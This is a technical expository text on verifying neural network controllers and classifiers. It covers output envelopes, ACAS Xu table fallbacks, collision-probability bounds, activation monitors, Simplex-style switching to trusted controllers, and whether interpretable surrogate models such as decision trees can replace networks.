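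Memory is a bigger problem than time. A linear function of three features has four coefficients, so at four bytes each, the upper functions of 3.5 million cells would take 56 MB, not counting the tests. If the limit is fixed, the engineer can make the comparison in advance, store only a yes or no in each leaf, and merge neighbouring leaves that have the same answer. In the example, this reduces the gate for the fitted line to one test, whether x is at most 0.8.

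### Keeping part of a lookup table

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, was designed around lookup tables. Once a second it takes the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, and the time until the two lose vertical separation. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables take up about 4 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Networks trained to imitate the tables are much smaller but sometimes give different advice.

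*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes a hybrid that uses the table only where the network has not been verified. The inputs are divided into boxes along the table's own grid. A box passes if every advisory the network could give inside it is also one the table gives for that box. Where the table changes from one advisory to another, both are allowed. DeepPoly checked the boxes in about 15 minutes, and two complete verifiers then took between 48 and 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided.

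During flight, a small program checks whether the current situation lies in a failed box. If it does, the system reads the advisory from a stored extract of the table. Otherwise, it runs the network. For an earlier set of networks, the list of failed boxes took up 974 kB. Each box needs 24 bytes, so about 40,000 of the 304,000 boxes had failed. Damour and colleagues also trained new networks on the entire table and encouraged them to overfit, because the only goal was to reproduce the table. Each of these networks had only about 170 failed boxes.

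The 304,000 boxes cover only situations in which each aircraft flies at one fixed speed and there is no vertical separation. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, but covering the full set of inputs would take about 37 billion boxes. The guarantee is also relative to the table, so if the table contains bad advice, the hybrid may repeat it.

### From single advisories to collisions

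Showing that the network gives good advice at each second doesn't prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because each turn changes the situation for the next advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed an early set of ACAS Xu networks together with the aircraft's motion and found the combination unsafe.

Katz, Julian and colleagues used cells to bound the probability of a collision in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021). They studied a related open-source system that tells pilots to climb or descend, with nine possible advisories. For each cell, a verifier listed every advisory the network could give. The method kept splitting cells with more than one possible advisory, down to a minimum size.

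It saved time by first running the network at the corners of each cell. If two corners gave different advisories, the cell needed splitting, and it could be split without calling the verifier. The corner outputs also showed which features to split on. This took 656 seconds on the full model, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

Katz and colleagues then combined the cells with a model of how the aircraft move, including random accelerations and pilots who respond late or wrongly. The bound on the collision probability for a cell c is

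P(c) = max over advisories a possible in c of Σ T(c′ | c, a) · P(c′),

where T(c′ | c, a) is the probability of moving to cell c′ after advisory a. Cells in which a collision has already occurred have P = 1. If a cell allows both a climb with a 2% risk and a descent with a 5% risk, the method records 5%, even if the network advises a descent in only one corner of the cell. It treats movement just as cautiously, by assuming that each random outcome leads to the most dangerous cell within reach.

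These cautious assumptions accumulate over 40 one-second steps. In a simplified test with two continuous aircraft variables, 340,000 cells gave a useless bound of 1. Splitting them into 8.9 million cells, mostly where the possible next cells differed in risk, lowered the bound to 0.0305. For the full model, ten days of computation on nine processor cores produced a bound of 0.0605 for the worst starting state, 40 seconds before the aircraft would come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The true risk may be much lower, particularly because pilots in the model accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The bound depends on that model, so a different account of how pilots respond would need a new calculation.

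### Comparing the output with the envelope

A system can also run the network and check that each output lies inside the envelope. This check cannot catch mistakes by the network that the verifier analysed, because a valid envelope contains that network's wrong answers too. An output outside the envelope therefore points to some other problem, such as a hardware fault, changed weights, an input that no cell covers, or an error in the proof.

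Suppose a memory fault changes the first output weight of the example network from 2 to 3. The output at x = 0.5 rises from 1 to 1.5, above the two-cell bound of 1, so the comparison reveals the fault. A different fault might change the constant inside the second unit from −1 to −0.8, making the output level off at 0.8 instead of 1. The table shows the share of inputs that would reveal each fault.

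| Envelope | Output weight 3 instead of 2 | Output levels off at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One cell, linear propagation | 0% | 7% |
| One cell, fitted line and its error | 36% | 0% |
| Two cells, linear propagation | 33% | 10% |

The first fault raises the output as high as 2 but never takes it outside the one-cell propagated envelope. From x = 0.5 onwards, the faulty output is x + 1, exactly equal to the upper function. The fitted band is tighter overall, but it is still wide enough that the second fault never takes the output outside it. Neither fault would affect the gate, which doesn't use the output. With the two-cell envelope, the gate accepts every input, so a network with the first fault could return 2 without triggering the fallback. A system that relies on a gate should therefore also check the output, with a small tolerance for rounding.

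The same kind of comparison can reveal faulty sensors if the bounds are on the physical system's state instead of the network's output. In *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, Lan (2023) continually computes lower and upper bounds on that state from a model of the system's motion and limits on the noise. A measurement outside the bounds suggests a sensor fault. The method also predicts the bounds one step ahead, so it can raise an alert before the system reaches an unsafe state. Lan tested it only in simulation, on a numerical example and a cruise-control system.

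### Boxes around internal activations

Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, calls it an inherent problem that a monitor may fail to recognise anything outside its specification, the set of conditions it was given to check. One response is to record a network's normal internal behaviour and give a warning when the network behaves differently.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built a monitor for image classifiers. They ran each trained network on its training images and recorded the values of the units in one or more layers near the output. For each class, they sorted the recorded values into clusters and drew the smallest possible box around each cluster. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor checks whether the values of these units lie in one of the predicted class's boxes, and rejects the prediction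 if they don't. The check takes two comparisons per unit for each box. Monitoring four layers took about 2 seconds for 10,000 handwritten digits.

Unlike the cells of an envelope, these boxes enclose only the values observed on the training data. The monitor is meant to detect novel inputs by checking for values outside the boxes, but a network that works correctly can also produce such values on an ordinary input. Suppose we build such a monitor for the hidden units A and B of the example network from the inputs −1, 0 and 0.3. On these inputs, A ranges from 0 to 0.3 and B is always 0. The input 0.6 makes A equal to 0.6 and triggers a warning, although the network works correctly there. The input −5 lies far outside the domain, but both units return 0, so the monitor accepts it.

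Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors by training networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then showing them images from all the classes. They measured false alarms and unknown images that the monitor missed. On a digit dataset with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by about 9% removed all the false alarms, but larger boxes also let more unknown digits through. A traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so they used coarser clusters and made every box 10% larger.

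Such a monitor could work alongside an envelope. The envelope bounds the output for every input in its domain, and the monitor's activation boxes give some evidence, but not proof, that an input resembles the training data. If an image network's proofs cover only small regions around known photographs, that evidence may be the only check available for a new photograph.

### Clipping and control envelopes

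Clipping to the network's own envelope changes nothing while the network works as analysed, because its outputs are already inside the envelope. With the output weight of 3, clipping to the two-cell envelope would lower every output above 1 to 1. This would keep the system within its limit but hide the fault unless the system recorded each correction.

Limits that come from the specification can change a network's outputs even when it is working normally. If the example's limit were 0.8 instead of 1.2, clipping would lower the output for every x above 0.4, which is 30% of the domain. The clipped output would be within the limit but might not be sensible. If the network chooses between separate actions, such as braking and accelerating, there may be no nearest permitted value to clip to.

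A *control envelope* instead specifies which actions are permitted in each state. Suppose a car is p metres from a wall, with p > 0, and its controller picks a velocity v at least once every T seconds. Negative velocities take the car towards the wall. The controller may pick any v for which p + Tv > 0, because the car can't then reach the wall before the next decision. As with the tank, the permitted actions lead from each safe state to another, so the car never reaches the wall.

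Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, describe three ways to apply such a rule to a network:

- A *monitor* tests each action that the network chooses and replaces a forbidden one with a fallback action.
- A *shield* removes the forbidden actions and takes the one that the network rates highest among the rest.
- An *advance proof* shows that the network never chooses a forbidden action in any state that the system can reach, so the system needs neither a monitor nor a shield.

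An envelope computed from the weights can help with the advance proof. If l is a lower function for a network that picks the velocity, it is enough to show that p + T·l(p) > 0 in every cell. For example, with T = 0.5 and l(p) = −1.5p, the left-hand side is 0.25p, which is positive for every permitted p.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, the method for such proofs. Realistic control envelopes involve squares and products, which ordinary network verifiers can't handle. The accompanying verifier therefore bounds these curved terms above and below with straight pieces, runs a standard verifier, and checks any apparent violation against the original formula. This keeps the method complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions.

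They applied it to collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs that advise pilots to climb or descend, with a separate network for each previous advisory. The other aircraft was in level flight, and the analysis left out "clear of conflict" advisories. They proved the networks that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. Each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions containing violations, which took roughly four to five and a half hours to list. In one case, the advice changed from a climb to a descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, a partial search found violations even for the first two networks.

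These results are compatible with the 6% bound that Katz and colleagues obtained for other networks of the same type, because the two standards differ. Teuber and colleagues consider a network unsafe if it allows even one avoidable collision, however unlikely, while the 6% bound limits the probability of a collision under one model of the aircraft. Teuber and colleagues suggest using the unsafe regions to retrain a network or build a fallback. A gate could store those regions in the same way as the failed boxes of ACAS Xu.

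### Monitors on a simulated highway

Prebet and colleagues tested all three approaches on a network that drives a car in a single lane. Their control envelope is a stopping-distance rule like that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and it assumes the car's own brakes are as weak as they could ever be. For example, suppose the car and the one ahead are both travelling at 20 metres per second. If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop, while the car ahead, braking at 5, needs 40. The gap must then exceed 10 metres plus a car's length and an allowance for the time before the next decision.

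The advance proof failed because the verifier found 14,917 regions in which the network broke the rule. Simulations started from those regions produced hundreds of crashes that braking would have prevented. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the car in front made an emergency stop in every run. The network crashed in 99.6% of the runs on its own and in none with either a monitor or a shield. The car in front had seldom braked hard in the simulator used to train the network.

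Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network with many more emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked hard. An engineer who relied on the test runs would probably have removed the monitor.

The experiments also showed how protection can fail when the simulator doesn't match the proof's assumptions. In the simulator's default setting, the action "brake" lowers a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. Prebet and colleagues had to use a setting in which braking always slows the car. The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the range that the proof allowed. The shield was designed to switch off when the world no longer matched its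 model, so they had to widen the range to keep it working. A gate instead calls the fallback for any input outside its domain, which is safer as long as the fallback works there.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

Most of these designs follow the *Simplex architecture*, which combines a capable but not fully trusted component with a simple, trusted one. Crenshaw (2008) credits it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. For example, a fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple test checks that the result is in order and contains the original items. If the test fails, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the list again.

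Controlling a machine is harder, because the machine can't go back and redo an action that went wrong. In the Simplex architecture, a *decision module* therefore has to hand control to the trusted controller before an action goes wrong. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and upgrading them during operation. Each system needs its own rule for when to switch.

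The rule depends on the trusted controller's *recoverable region*, the set of states from which that controller can keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. At speed v and deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 4 metres at 4 metres per second and 2 metres per second squared. If an obstacle is 4.5 metres away, the rover can still stop in time. But if the next decision comes 0.2 seconds later, the rover will by then be only 3.7 metres away, so the decision module must switch now. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for this delay, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system can move in one time step.

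An envelope can supply the limit on what the network might do during that step. In the tank example, where the fallback is to close the valve, the gate can let the network act whenever the current level plus the upper function's value is at most 60 litres. The network can then add at most 1 litre when the tank holds 59 litres, and nothing when it is full.

The trusted controller only has to keep the system safe, not do the network's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For a rover, stopping is enough. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so ACAS Xu needs a fallback that still gives useful advice. A car on a highway may be able to stop, but braking hard for the car in front can cause a collision from behind. The proof by Prebet and colleagues considers only one other car at a time, either ahead or behind,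 so it doesn't cover a car with others both ahead and behind.

A fallback also offers little protection if it fails together with the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running several copies of a component doesn't protect against design faults they all share, and recommends combining different algorithms or sensors. If the gate calls the fallback because a sensor reading is invalid, a fallback that relies on the same sensor can't help. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design for a network that steers taxiing aircraft, in which run-time monitors switch to a safe alternative when they detect unsafe or unexpected behaviour. The design aims to maintain safety even if the network behaves unexpectedly.

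### Switching back and forth

After the danger has passed, the decision module can return control to the network. With the gate based on the fitted line, the module would switch controllers at every step if a reading wavered between 0.79 and 0.81. The resulting jerks could wear out equipment or disturb passengers. A stricter threshold for switching back prevents this. If the network regains control only when x falls below 0.7, small fluctuations around 0.8 no longer cause repeated switching, but the fallback handles some inputs between 0.7 and 0.8 that the envelope has certified.

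*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids sudden changes by blending the two controllers' outputs, with weights that shift as the risk changes. The blend needs its own safety argument, because if one controller steers left of a tree and the other steers right, their average may steer into it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites the difficulty of formally certifying blended control as one reason to prefer the plain switch.

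Frequent switching is at least safe if both controllers keep the system in the same recoverable region. Suppose the gate accepts a network action only when the system will still be in the region at the next decision, and the fallback never leaves the region either. The region is then forward invariant, meaning that no sequence of switches can take the system out of it. The system may still achieve nothing, though. For example, a rover could brake near an obstacle, hand control back to a network that drives at the obstacle again, and repeat this until its battery runs out.

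## If a simple model bounds the network closely, why not use the simple model?

An engineer with a good envelope could use a simple model, such as the envelope's midpoint, for every decision rather than only as a fallback. If the gap between the bounds is small, this surrogate's outputs are almost the same as the network's, and a person may be able to read it, so the network seems unnecessary. If the gap is large, the surrogate is a poor substitute, but the envelope also rules out so little that its guarantee seems nearly worthless.

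### What a tight envelope implies

Suppose a surrogate g stays within ε of the network f on the whole domain, and a loss function measures how costly an output is, given the correct answer. If moving the output by one unit changes the loss by at most K, the two losses at any input differ by at most K·|f(x) − g(x)|, which is at most Kε. The same limit holds for averages, so

|expected loss of f − expected loss of g| ≤ Kε

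for every distribution of inputs within the domain.

For example, the two-piece surrogate for the example network (0, then x + 0.25) has a uniform error of 0.25. If the network's outputs are exactly right and the loss is the absolute error, K is 1, so the network's average loss can be at most 0.25 lower than the surrogate's. With inputs spread evenly over the domain, the difference is 0.0625. Similarly, every answer that the SMiLE digit classifier certified was one that a linear classifier would have given.

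The bound is weak when K is large. A common loss for predicted probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. If a patient has a rare disease, a network that assigned the disease a probability of 0.011 has a loss of 4.5, and a surrogate that assigned it 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. The outputs differ by only 0.01 but the losses differ by 2.4, and K grows without limit as the probabilities approach zero.

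For decisions with a threshold, no finite K exists. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, and half of the applicants would repay. The network gives 0.51 to those who would repay and 0.49 to those who wouldn't, so it makes no errors. The constant surrogate 0.5 is within 0.01 of the network everywhere, but it approves everyone and is wrong half the time. A weaker bound still holds, because the two models can decide differently only where g is within ε of the threshold. Their error rates therefore differ by at most the share of inputs in that range. Here the range contains every applicant, but if it contained 3% of them, the network could be at most three percentage points more accurate.

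The bound also compares the two models on the same inputs, but a controller's outputs affect its later inputs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a task in which a controller that differs from the best one in a single state gets no reward. Another controller gets almost the maximum reward even though it differs from the best one in every state it passes through except the last.

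### What a loose envelope can still guarantee

An envelope needs to be tight only near the limit, so the constant bounds 0 and 1 are enough to prove that the example network never exceeds 1.2. Their midpoint, the constant 0.5, would be useless as a replacement for the network because its average error is 0.44 when inputs are spread evenly. The proof holds whatever values the network computes between 0 and 1.

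A surrogate that bounds the network tightly may not be simple, because it may need millions of cells or tens of thousands of parameters. If a surrogate is both tight and small, and the loss changes gradually with the output, the engineer should probably use it instead of the network.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should use interpretable models from the start for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. The usual alternative is to add a separate explanation to a black box, a model too complicated or secret for people to follow. If the explanation always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

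This argument also works only if the interpretable model is accurate enough. Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. For example, US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors, to predict reoffending. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one.

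In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the researchers find faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task.

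An envelope addresses part of this criticism by limiting how far the simple model and the network can disagree at every input, but there is still reason to try a simple model first. Rudin acknowledges that this can take considerable work, since finding the best small model is often a hard optimisation problem.

For tabular data, the evidence on accuracy is fairly favourable to Rudin. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of interpretable additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were slightly more accurate than interpretable models.

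Replacing a network with a simple model is harder for images. Rudin and several coauthors argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult vision benchmarks. But they mean neural networks designed to be interpretable, so this is not evidence that a linear function or a small tree could solve them. Fleisher notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that many developers see a significant accuracy advantage for deep networks in visual recognition, translation and games.

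Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add that an equally good simple model may be hard to find or may not exist. They also deny that trust requires understanding. People trust paracetamol because of clinical testing and the institutions behind it, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Conversely, we would stop trusting a transparent rule for allocating donor organs if we saw that it penalised owners of red sports cars. They argue that a model deserves trust if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms. An envelope can support the claim that a model is reliable, but it can't provide the ethical justification.

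### Trees that replace controllers

Controllers provide a direct test of the objection, because a tree can operate the same simulated machine as the network it came from. Bastani and colleagues introduced an influential method called VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Run the network in a simulator and record each state with the network's action.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records, giving more weight to states where a bad action would be costly.
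3. Let the tree take control, and record what the network would have done in the states that the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the data and fit a new tree. Repeat, and keep the best tree.

VIPER uses the tree as the controller in place of the network, so the proofs only have to cover the tree, and VIPER doesn't bound the difference between the two. On the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score. On a simplified version, a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly in tests, but a solver found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues added one condition at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. The original network didn't fail on that example, but they had no way of knowing whether it failed on others.

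*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the network and uses a tree only for the proof. Like other exact trees, this one tests which hidden units are active. It also tests whether one action's score exceeds another's, and it omits branches that no input can reach. The paper calls it a soft decision tree, although each input follows a single path. The tree always chooses the same action as the network, so any proof about one holds for the other.

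A proof about a controller's behaviour over time needs a copy of the controller for every step. Using the tree makes each copy simpler because it needs no variables for hidden units. This made verification up to 21 times faster for a car climbing out of a valley and up to twice as fast for balancing a pole on a cart, though the networks had only two and four inputs respectively. Chang and colleagues used their own general-purpose solver and left fuller comparisons with leading verification tools to future work. Their upper bound on the tree's size is polynomial in the width of the layers, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of layers. The tree also took longer to run for networks with more layers, which is a reason to keep running the network even when ε is 0.

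Recent comparisons show that trees do well on some tasks and badly on others. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) converted ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows the average rewards for six of them.

| Simulated task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
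| Landing a spacecraft, engines on or off | 149 | 233 |
| Landing a spacecraft, variable thrust | 262 | 236 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

A larger tree might do better on the last two tasks. Bastani and colleagues used a tree with 9,757 nodes for the half-cheetah and kept 96% of their network's reward, although that network scored less than half as much as the one in the table. Some trees can also be made much smaller. On the landing task with variable thrust, pruning the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered its reward only from 237 to 206, though results varied widely between attempts.

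In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 simple controllers, including linear models, trees and very small networks. No type offered the best trade-off between reward and simplicity on every task. A tree was best for Pong and a small network for landing a spacecraft. None of the controllers solved Seaquest, a video game with 180 state variables.

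A tree can outperform the network it imitates, and in that case a tight bound around the network guarantees closeness to the worse model. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to keep a simulated electricity grid running, then fitted a tree with 100 leaves to it. The tree's choice matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network. The network was only partly trained and sometimes picked poor actions at random, while the tree consistently used the network's most common choices.

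Average reward can hide important differences between the simple model and the network. In one trial the tree briefly loaded a power line to more than 120% of its limit. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree balanced a pendulum in all 50 trials but rapidly switched the direction of its force where the network had acted smoothly.

Another risk is proving a property of the tree and then deploying the network, which may not have that property. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to networks that coordinate drones, and the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. A model checker estimated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, below the limit of 1%. For the networks, Farooq and Iqbal relied on simulations,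 whose results differed from the verified ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. The simulations are useful evidence, but with 97.9% agreement, a drone's network and tree would still differ on about four decisions in 200 steps. A proof for the networks would need a guarantee that covers those decisions.

### Does an envelope explain the network?

A person can read a tree with a few leaves, but the trees for the drones had about 1,800 to 4,200. According to *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), even a tree with five splits has to be traced path by path. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that a computer can always list the rules behind an action chosen by one of VIPER's trees, but people can't work through a deep tree.

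Kohler and colleagues measure the effort of following one decision separately from that of reading the whole model. In a balanced tree with 4,096 leaves, each decision takes 12 tests, which a patient reader could check, but nobody could keep all the leaves in mind. A small network can take less time to read in full than a large tree. Similarly, an envelope with thousands of cells can show why one output must stay within its limits without giving an overview of the network.

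Even a single pair of linear bounds can be a misleading explanation. On [−1, 1], both 1.5x − 0.5 and −0.5x − 0.5 are valid lower functions for the example network. The second falls as x rises, although the network's output never falls. That downward slope comes from the choice of relaxation and doesn't show how the network uses x.

A surrogate fitted to data can also mislead by depending on a feature that the original model ignores. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A uniform bound can help settle such questions. Suppose a network ignores race, but a surrogate adds 0.3 to the score of one racial group. For two people who differ only in race, the network gives equal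 outputs and the surrogate gives outputs 0.3 apart, so the surrogate is off by at least 0.15 for one of them. A proven error bound below 0.15, on a domain that includes both people, would therefore rule out this surrogate. A bound on the average error over real records might not, because few records differ only in race.

A small uniform error still doesn't show that two models compute their outputs in the same way. Fleisher argues that an explanation doesn't need to show this. Scientists gain understanding from idealised models that deliberately misrepresent some details, and he thinks a surrogate can also provide understanding without perfect fidelity. *SIDEs* (2024) agrees that falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad, but proposes a framework for telling successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. A uniform error bound could help with this by showing how far the surrogate's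 outputs can be from the network's. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can also make clinicians who work with AI more accurate.

A surrogate can match most of a network's behaviour but miss the part that made the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, a network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92, but its R² on the real costs was only 0.67, so the linear model fitted to the data was the better choice for this task. An R² of 0.92 leaves a typical difference between surrogate and network of √0.08, or 0.28 standard deviations of the network's predictions. The network's typical error was √0.13, or 0.36 standard deviations of the real costs, so a surrogate that differed from it by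 that much could be much less accurate.

A second experiment in *Faithful to What?* trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The network predicted prices better than its linear surrogate in that range, but the surrogate did better in the top 10%, where neither model had seen any data. This reversal could not be detected from the surrogate's fit to the network, which had an R² of about 0.65 in both ranges.
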